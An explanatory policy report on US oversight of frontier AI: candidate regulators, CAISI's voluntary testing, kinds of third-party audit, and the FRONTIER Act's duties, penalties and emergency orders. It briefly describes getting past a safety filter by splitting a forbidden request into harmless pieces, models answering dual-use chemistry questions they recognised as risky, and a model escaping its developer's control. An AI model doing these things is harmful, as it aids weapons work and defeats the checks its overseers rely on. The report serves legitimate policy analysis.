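# Where US AI Regulators Should Sit, and the Role of Third-Party AI Auditors

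## What an AI regulator would do, and what an audit is

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No federal statute specifies what developers must test before releasing these models, and no federal agency licenses them. A few states have passed their own laws. In 2026, members of Congress, the White House and AI companies proposed rival plans for federal oversight, which differ on who should be in charge. The candidates include an office in the Commerce Department, a new agency, the energy and security departments, the existing regulators of banks and medicines, and government-licensed private firms. Many of the plans also rely on outside auditors.

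Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill that has not passed, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer.

### The jobs of a regulator

The word "regulator" covers at least six jobs: writing rules, testing models, approving or licensing them, receiving incident reports, ordering a halt, and punishing breaches. One body can do nearly all of them, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, but they can also be split among several bodies. As an example, a hypothetical developer called Quarry is about to release Quarry 5, a model that is good at chemistry, in a country where a different body does each job.

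An office in the Commerce Department wrote the rule that requires Quarry to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The office used rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a rule that binds companies under a statute. Guidance can also go through a draft and public comments, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. For example, NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from an AI model.

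Government scientists then test Quarry 5 and find that it helps a beginner plan the synthesis of a toxic agent. They can report this, but they cannot stop the release. That decision belongs to a separate commission, which grants a licence on condition that Quarry adds a filter. (A licence differs from a registration, where the company files a form and pays a fee. Under the FRONTIER Act large developers would register, and the government's licences would go to outside reviewers, not to models.)

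Two months after the release, intruders copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Quarry has 72 hours to report the theft to a state emergency office. A cabinet secretary learns of the theft and issues an emergency order, a temporary command to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. The secretary cannot fine Quarry for leaving the weights unprotected. An attorney general has to sue, and a court sets the penalty.

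Real proposals divide the work similarly. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, license the reviewers and receive the incident reports, while the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in would bring the lawsuits.

An argument for giving "AI regulation" to a particular body may therefore hold for one job but not another. A laboratory full of chemists is well suited to testing a model but probably not to preparing a lawsuit. If the jobs are split, an official who must order a halt within hours depends on testers who answer to someone else, and a warning can fail to reach that official. If they are combined, whoever approved a model has a reason to doubt later reports that it is dangerous.

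### The federal bodies on offer

Congress must grant any new power to bind private companies, whichever body holds it. The choice of body mostly determines who controls the people who use that power.

| Kind of body | Who appoints its leaders | Who funds it | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in a cabinet department | The president, usually with the Senate's consent, for senior posts; the department's secretary for most others | Congress, through the department's budget, sometimes with fees from industry | The president or the secretary, generally at will |
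| Independent agency | The president nominates members for fixed terms, and the Senate confirms them | Congress, often with fees from industry | The president, traditionally only for cause |
| White House task force | The president, who usually picks officials with other full-time posts | The White House and the member agencies, from existing budgets | The president, at will |
| Private body under government supervision | Its owners, members or board; in some cases the supervising agency | Fees from the companies it oversees or reviews | Its own board, and in some cases the supervising agency |

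Under secretaries normally need the Senate's consent, but the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security. Dismissal at will can be abrupt. The small Commerce office that tests AI models lost a newly hired director within days in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are independent agencies, meaning federal bodies outside the cabinet departments. Traditionally, presidents could remove their members only for a reason such as neglect of duty. President Trump has dismissed members of several such commissions without giving such a reason, so anyone who proposes a new AI commission for its independence has to explain how independent it would be.

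A task force is the quickest body to set up, because the president needs no vote in Congress, and the easiest to abolish. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the current one, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Such a group can coordinate agencies and press companies for promises, but it cannot fine anyone unless one of its members already has that power by statute.

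Finance already has private bodies with public duties, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar proposal for AI is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess developers or their models. Officials would not choose an IVO's chief executive, but they would have power over it through its licence. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence on finding, for example, that the IVO was no longer independent of the AI industry.

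### Three kinds of outside review

People use "audit" loosely for three exercises, and Quarry 5 can undergo all three. Suppose Quarry's safety framework contains one promise about chemistry. Before any release, Quarry will measure how much the model helps a beginner with dangerous syntheses, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score passes 40, Quarry will switch on a filter that blocks such requests, and its head of safety will have to sign off on the release.

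An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers give two groups of beginners the same chemistry tasks, let only one group use Quarry 5, and compare the results. The score is 46.

DualChem, which appeared in October 2026, is a real evaluation of a related kind. The data company Scale AI built it in partnership with the government's testing office. It contains 600 "dual-use" chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They generally answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. These results are evidence about the models, but they don't show whether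 a developer kept its promises.

A **compliance audit** is an outside check of whether a company did what its framework or the law requires. Quarry's auditor checks the test log, the release date, the record of when the filter went live and the head of safety's signature. Quarry passes if these records are in order, and the auditor may never examine the model itself.

An **adequacy assessment** is an outside judgement of whether a company's safeguards are good enough, whatever its own framework says. Quarry's assessor asks where the number 40 came from and tries to get past the filter. If a patient user can do so by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, Quarry has kept every promise and still released a dangerous model. Conversely, a developer that ran its test a week late has breached its framework even if the model turns out to be harmless.

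The FRONTIER Act would require both the audit and the assessment, from different sets of companies. Every large frontier developer would hire a third party once a year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. Only the very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need continuing assessments by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is far harder to judge than what an audit checks, such as whether a test came before a release. But the audit has an obvious weakness, because a developer can make it easier to pass by promising little in its framework.

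The other distinction concerns who does the reviewing. In a first-party review, the company examines itself. In a second-party review, someone with a stake in the company's product does so, typically a customer. A third-party reviewer neither built the model nor plans to buy it. Suppose that a hospital group wants Quarry 5 for its laboratories:

| | First party: Quarry's own staff | Second party: the hospital group | Third party: an outside body |
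|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Engineers run the beginner test before release | Hospital chemists try the model on their own questions | A laboratory runs a test that Quarry has never seen |
| Check of compliance | Internal auditors compare the test log with the release date | The hospital's lawyers check the promises in its contract | An audit firm checks the records against the published framework |
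| Judgement of adequacy | The safety team debates whether 40 is the right threshold | The hospital decides whether the filter is good enough for its own staff | An assessor judges the threshold and the filter, and reports to a regulator |

Only the right-hand column is third-party auditing in the usual sense, and even there the auditor may be less independent than the term suggests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay the third party that audits its compliance, although neither could hold a financial interest in the other and the fee could not depend on the result. Some writers on AI would call this auditor a second party, because the company under review is also the client. This arrangement is already normal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for still resting on tests by the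 companies themselves or by outside vendors they select.

News reports often don't specify which exercise an "auditor" will perform. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) is a headline that could describe any of the three exercises.

### CAISI, the government's tester

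The federal government does have a body that evaluates frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, an agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*).

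Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and changed its emphasis in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The office kept its testing work, with a focus on what he called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also had to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is odd for a possible regulator because it makes the office partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

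On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let government evaluators examine models before public release, and often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that the evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Testing can continue after release, and some can take place in classified settings. By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

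A developer may decline to take part in any of this. Lutnick's 2025 statement describes the arrangements as "voluntary agreements", and CAISI's role rests on the Commerce Secretary's direction. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it cannot block the release or impose a fine. CAISI does only one of a regulator's six jobs, testing, and it writes guidance instead of rules.

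In autumn 2026 the office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The proposals published before the change use the older name.

### What happened in 2026, and what is law

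- **20 March:** The White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress.
- **Early June:** President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government access to models before release, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, explains.
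- **23 July:** Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as referred to committee.
- **29 September:** Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord, which Semafor, in a passage that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes, calls "nonbinding".
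- **3 November:** Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January 2027.

None of these events created a federal duty for frontier developers to publish a safety framework, submit to a test or hire an auditor. The accord and the CAISI agreements are promises. The FRONTIER Act would create such duties, but if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

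The legal duties come from the states. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires outside review, and CSIS notes that a developer need only disclose whether it used any. Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026, which does require outside review. California added two laws that September, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. S.B. 813 directs a state agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, and A.B. 1405 calls for a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Neither system is running yet.

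The federal government can still restrict a model with powers that Congress granted for other purposes. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

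## The case for relying on existing agencies

On 20 March, less than three months before the government restricted Anthropic's models, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It asked lawmakers to work instead through existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and through industry-led standards. The law firm Steptoe traces the framework to an executive order of 11 December 2025, in which President Trump told two advisers to draft recommendations for legislation.

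A sector regulator is an agency that oversees one part of the economy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, oversees medicines and medical devices. Industry-led standards are technical norms that companies and engineers write in committees. They are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. The White House also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules.

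### Why supporters prefer the regulators that exist

The argument is that the harm an AI model can do depends on how it is used. One model can draft a birthday card, read a mammogram and help to decide on a loan, and a mistake matters very differently in each case. If a hospital uses Quarry 5, the hypothetical model from the previous section, to look for tumours, the people best placed to judge it are those who know how often radiologists miss tumours and what happens to the patients. The FDA employs such people. A new AI commission would have to hire its own, along with experts in banking, aviation and every other field.

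Supporters add that much of existing law already covers AI. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the letter, and lenders that buy software must still follow credit rules. The White House relied on this argument in its framework, which would displace state laws on AI development but let states enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed the plan in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. It is mainly concerned about the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and it wants a light-touch national framework partly to keep the United States ahead of China. It contrasts a "try-first" policy with the "regulate-first" approach it sees in a 291-page bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. R Street objects to the bill's open-ended liability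 and says the bill "even flirts with" nationalising AI labs.

In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House task force on AI, said the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to have an agency, because Congress usually creates agencies so that someone can revise the rules without a new Act.

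### The FDA and medical devices

The FDA is the supporters' best example. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives it authority over medical devices, including software intended by its maker to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, based on evidence that they are safe and effective. The FDA can therefore keep a device off the market, and it can order a recall if one later proves dangerous.

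This system suits AI poorly because developers keep changing their products. Congress partly fixed this in 2022 by letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. A company might propose to retrain its tumour detector on images from new scanners, provided the detector still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test set. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

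The FDA has continued to refine how it regulates AI devices. It published draft guidance on managing them over their whole life in January 2025, and updated its guidance on change plans that August. By mid-2025 its public list included more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices. In November 2025 its advisers met to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, widening the range of products it does not actively regulate.

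The FDA's authority over a product depends on the product's intended use. A developer that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims for it is generally not selling a medical device, even if millions of people ask the assistant about their symptoms. In 2016, Congress also excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided that the professionals can check the basis of its advice themselves.

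Suppose a start-up builds a tumour detector on top of Quarry 5. The FDA can demand evidence from the start-up, ask what happens when Quarry updates the model, and refuse to clear the detector. But it cannot tell Quarry to delay releasing Quarry 5, and it has no reason to ask whether the model helps people make nerve agents.

### The FTC and deceptive products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much wider remit. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

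Most of the FTC's recent AI cases concern deception, particularly "AI-washing", or false claims about what an AI product does. In May 2026 the agency sued three marketing companies over an "Active Listening" tool that they advertised as AI-powered. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth such case since 2024. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses.

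The penalties vary widely. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. Workado had to stop making the claim, notify its customers and accept monitoring, but it paid nothing. In August 2025 the FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn with its services. The 2026 settlement banned Air AI from marketing business opportunities and included an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators could not pay it, and they will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported.

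Workado escaped a fine because of a gap in the FTC Act. Section 5 carries no fine for a first offence, so the FTC generally needs a breach of an earlier order or of a more specific rule before it can seek one. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money in court.

The ban on unfair practices could in principle also cover a product that is honestly described but dangerous. The FTC came close to applying it this way in 2024 with an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that people could use to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 it set the order aside, citing the administration's AI Action Plan. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that the agency now pursues false statements about AI products and has largely retreated from policing what the products can do.

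In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the FTC proposed going further in one respect, by using Section 5 against companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards goals such as an ideological agenda (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Ordinary "hallucinations", in which a model makes things up, would not by themselves be a violation (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the draft violates the First Amendment and exceeds the FTC's authority. The phrase "unfair or deceptive" is broad enough to give officials wide discretion, although supporters of existing law often present it as a restraint on government.

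The FTC could sue Quarry if it advertised a filter it knew was useless. But if Quarry truthfully announced that its model helps beginners make toxic agents, it would not be deceiving anyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act also does not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

### The gap before deployment

The main objection to relying on sector regulators is that none of them is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone deploys it. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, and the model's skill at finding security flaws in software caused alarm in Washington, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes. While Mythos was still inside the company, intruders could have stolen it or staff could have misused it, and neither risk involved a medical device or a misled customer.

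Part of the gap remains after a model is released. A hospital, a bank and a water company may all use the same model, and each has its own regulator. Three agencies could then examine the same weakness separately, even though only the developer can fix it.

One reply is that liability fills the gap, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test early. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials see a version of this in securities law, where they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have legal consequences that "rival traditional government oversight". Presumably, once an auditor has warned a board about a danger, directors who mislead investors about it risk a lawsuit. That risk could influence a company before it releases anything. However, securities law protects investors from false statements, and a company can tell its investors the truth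 about a model that endangers everyone else.

The White House also weakened this reply in its own framework. It warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children, and said states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. A terrorist's use of Quarry 5 would be such a case. Liability also deters only up to the amount a defendant can pay. Frontier developers are far richer than Air AI, but the damage from a pandemic could exceed the value of any company.

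Voluntary testing is a better answer. Developers already let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine models before release, and this has had results. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model, although it considered the request excessive. But developers can refuse testing, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

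The third reply is that a coordinating office could find the gaps and assign them to agencies. Kupor told Curi that the task force might end up recommending that federal agencies divide AI regulation among themselves. But a coordinator can only distribute powers that the agencies already have. If no agency can require a test before release, Congress would have to grant that power. It could grant it to an existing agency, so the objection does not yet justify a new body.

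### Does the administration still hold this view?

As of early December 2026, the administration still opposes a new rulemaking body, but since 2 June it has acted as if sector regulators are not enough.

On that day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order gives no role to the FDA or the FTC.

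Lawyers disagreed with the White House about how much had changed. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models, and a June alert from Arnold & Porter (2026) called it a "notable departure". According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. Both descriptions have some basis. The March framework had already asked Congress to make sure that security agencies could understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But officials who examine a model before its release are acting before harm appears in a particular use.

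The administration came closest to abandoning its position in July. The White House was reviewing a plan for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the stockbrokers' watchdog FINRA does, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. It would have created a new regulator, although its defenders could have called it a form of industry-led standards because companies would have helped set them. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

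By autumn the administration had returned to voluntary measures. When it announced its safety accord with six companies on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The dates the companies accepted on 3 December are also voluntary, and Stan points out that their auditors have no deadline for finishing.

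Curi describes a divided administration. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while the adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that it would slow development. Gold reports that the task force has 120 days from 15 October to complete its work, so its recommendations are due around mid-February 2027. By then Democrats will control Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that any AI bill will still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

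## The case for an office in the Commerce Department

If Congress gives a federal body binding power over frontier models, the Commerce Department is an obvious place to put it. The department already includes CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements; NIST, which writes technical standards; and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on most civilian technology, including AI chips.

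Supporters of Commerce first cite the expertise of CAISI's staff, who already know the developers and some of their unreleased models. A new agency would have to negotiate for the same access while the models kept improving. A regulator also needs skill in measurement, which NIST and its predecessor have worked on since 1901. A rule that requires developers to test for "chemical uplift" means little until people agree how to measure it.

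Export controls have given the department experience making rules that bind companies. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments, to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. So Commerce can move fast when the law allows it. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, and the main AI bill would not do the same for AI rules. Deciding who may receive a technology is also poor preparation for judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

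The White House also gave the department a larger role in its own plans. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order that President Trump signed on 2 June included the Commerce Secretary in consultations over pre-release testing, unlike the May draft. The testing is voluntary, however, and Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

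OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would strengthen CAISI. A developer can reasonably want one competent counterpart in government instead of several that each ask for different tests. It also has a more self-interested reason to favour CAISI, which has never had the power to refuse it anything. CAISI could test models better with more staff and computers, but it would still need new legal powers to stop a release.

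The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national AI laboratory. The Energy Department's national laboratories are a precedent. Contractors run most of them, so they can pay scientists more than the civil service does. An AI laboratory could ease the shortage of public testers, though another body would still have to act on its results.

The main argument against Commerce is that its mission is to help American business. The Secretary who would have to suspend a leading American model also promotes American exports. CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation creates a milder version of the same conflict.

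### The June draft and H.R. 9363

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have written CAISI into law and made its director the main federal official for frontier models. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director. CAISI would have licensed outside verifiers, read their reports, received reports of safety incidents and referred violations to the attorney general. Its guidance to developers would have stayed voluntary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

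The draft would have given CAISI generous resources. It authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to approve the money in a spending bill. CAISI could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers, and spent them without an annual vote. It could have paid technical experts up to the vice president's salary, well above the normal civil-service scale.

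But the draft also gave CAISI 27 duties, lettered A to AA. These included running the system of licensed verifiers, developing ways to label synthetic images, and compiling a list of occupations for which the country should train more workers. The whole section would have expired three years after enactment, perhaps while the office was still learning to do this work.

One clause would have made it hard for CAISI to be both tester and regulator. It barred every level of government from regulating a company's activity using information the company had given CAISI about it. This makes sense for voluntary testing, because developers will share alarming results more readily if the results can't lead to a fine. But CAISI was also supposed to review audits and refer violations for prosecution, and the clause, read literally, could have blocked some of those referrals.

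The House Science Committee took up the testing half of the design separately, and on 25 June it advanced Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which would write the AI standards office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A substitute text from the committee (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of enactment.

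The committee's summary of *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* covers identifying risks, coordinating with industry and promoting secure technology. It mentions no licences or fines. CAISI now exists only by direction of the Commerce Secretary, so a later Secretary could close it or give it other work. If H.R. 9363 became law, closing the office would take another Act, although Congress could still refuse to fund it.

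### How the FRONTIER Act would work

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan lists four other sponsors, two from each party. Obernolte's office called the bill a "national, risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps much of the June draft's system for frontier models but does not mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also cuts the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. None of the bill's duties is in force.

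The House of Representatives text counts computation from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under 10^26 operations by splitting the work into stages. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Raising it would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The inability to lower it is a weakness if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with fewer operations, because only Congress could then reduce the threshold.

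Above the threshold, a developer's duties depend on its size. The bill measures size by the total revenue and total AI spending of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
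| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | The duties above, plus a public safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All the duties above, plus continuing assessments by a licensed verifier |

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: one setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, one covering the licensing of verifiers, and one defining which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new disclosures. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow." Still, 180 days is very little time for rulemaking, which often takes agencies more than a year.

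Late rules would affect the tiers differently. Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had finished the rules. The very large developers' extra duty would start only a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence, so a two-year delay in the licensing rules would also delay the closest scrutiny of the biggest companies by two years.

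Suppose the Act has been in force for several years when Quarry, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, trains a new model. It uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for the initial training and 0.3 × 10^26 more for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Quarry is now a frontier developer. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI in the past 36 months, but its revenue was $40 million, so it stays in the lowest tier.

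The next year, Quarry's revenue for the period passes $50 million, and on 1 March it qualifies as large. It has 90 days, until 30 May, to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. Some years later, with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending, it is still classed as large. It will need a licensed verifier once its AI spending reaches $10 billion.

Now suppose that Quarry breaks a promise while it is in the middle tier, when it has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. Its model scores 46 on the chemistry test, above the framework's limit of 40, but Quarry releases it without the promised filter and takes 30 days to switch the filter on. The bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so Quarry has broken the law as well as its promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day:

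30 days × $1 million = $30 million

That is 1% of what Quarry has spent on AI over the period. If the head of safety also failed to sign off on the release, a court might count a second violation and double the maximum. Failing to register for 30 days would cost $10,000 a day, or $300,000. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost up to $300 million, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An attorney general would have to go to court to seek any of these penalties.

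### Emergency orders

The Act's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

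The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and take effect when the developer received it. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a written finding, with supporting facts, and issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

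Suppose Quarry receives a provisional order and waits the full 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If Quarry requests the hearing on day 1 instead, it gets a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless a final order replaces it. The first two orders together could keep the model offline for 135 days.

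For most of the provisional period, Quarry could not get a judge to review the evidence, because courts could hear only constitutional claims until there was a final order. The hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, although the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. After a final order, Quarry could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but suing would not suspend the order.

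Whether that is fair depends on which mistake seems worse. A wrong order could cost a developer 45 days of sales, and a Secretary could use an order to punish a company that had annoyed the president. But if a judge could freeze the order on the first day, a model that someone was using to build a weapon might stay online during the litigation. The bill reduces the risk of abuse by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days. It also bars a second provisional order on the same facts.

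The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, the department's AI specialist, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model that the Under Secretary considered safe, or leave one running that the Under Secretary considered dangerous.

The same section would also take power away from the rest of the government. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Under the Act, such a directive would be unenforceable if it were based on imminent catastrophic risk, but it might still stand if it were based on another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

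### An office in one line

The July bill gives the Under Secretary all these duties but provides for the position in a single line of its definitions, which gives the title and has the Secretary appoint its holder. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no section establishes the office, authorises money for it or gives it special hiring powers. The Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

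Earlier bills were more detailed about setting up an office. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that never passed, would have created an AI Safety Review Office under another new Under Secretary of Commerce (ETO AGORA's copy). It had a full section to establish the office (GovInfo version, table of contents).

The criticism is largely right, although Congress could fund the office through Commerce's ordinary budget and the Secretary could hire staff under normal civil-service rules. Those rules would limit the office to ordinary government pay while it competed with frontier developers for the same engineers. It would also have to find a leader, recruit a staff and finish three sets of rules within 180 days.

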